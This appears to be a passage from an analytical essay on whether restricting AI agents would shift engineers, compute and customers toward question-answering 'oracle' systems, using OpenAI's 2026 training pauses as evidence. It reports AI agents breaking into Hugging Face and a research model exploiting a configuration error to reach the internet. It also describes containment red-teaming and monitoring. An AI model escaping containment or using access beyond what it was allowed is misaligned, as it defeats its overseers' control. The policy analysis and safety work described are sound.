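Engineers, computing power and customers might move to systems that only answer questions if governments or companies restricted agents. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small test of this idea.

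In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity.

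In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI used the pause to improve containment. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut training off from the live internet. It also kept working on agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which models still learn to browse and use tools. On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI previewed the Decisions API, its most oracle-like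 product that autumn, which was partly a component for agents.

The longer-term effect has been to slow OpenAI down. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Slower releases would make it easier for LawZero to catch up, but only if other developers slowed down too.

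The September pause is weak evidence about customers, because eleven days is too short for a company to replace an agent with another product, and because the pause mainly affected training and internal work, so most customers had little reason to look for an alternative. It is better evidence about developers, since OpenAI had a serious reason to distrust its agents and chose to pay for isolation and monitoring. If monitoring adds a fifth to the computing bill, it will usually cost much less than having employees carry out every step.

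Researchers have asked for stronger measures. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, as The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reported. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded that the AI Act was already sufficient. Even if governments adopted the proposal, it would mainly make agents with hacking abilities more expensive to develop and test, which would probably create more demand for guardrails than for oracles.

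Engineers could change jobs without any new law. The same month, Bengio published an open letter urging employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. A search found no count of how many had joined LawZero as a result. Even a few could make a difference, because LawZero needs only about 60 more people to reach its target for 2027, and few people have run very large training projects. Bengio told CBS News that most computing power goes into training future models. This is harder to redirect than staff, because a company that pauses a training run still controls the machines.

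Customers would have a stronger reason to choose an oracle if a lasting rule required a person to approve every action an agent took, at least in fields such as banking or medicine. In the earlier example of the online shop, the programmer needed 12 steps to repair the fault with an oracle and three with an agent. If the agent ran ten commands and she had to approve each one, her total with the agent would rise to 13.
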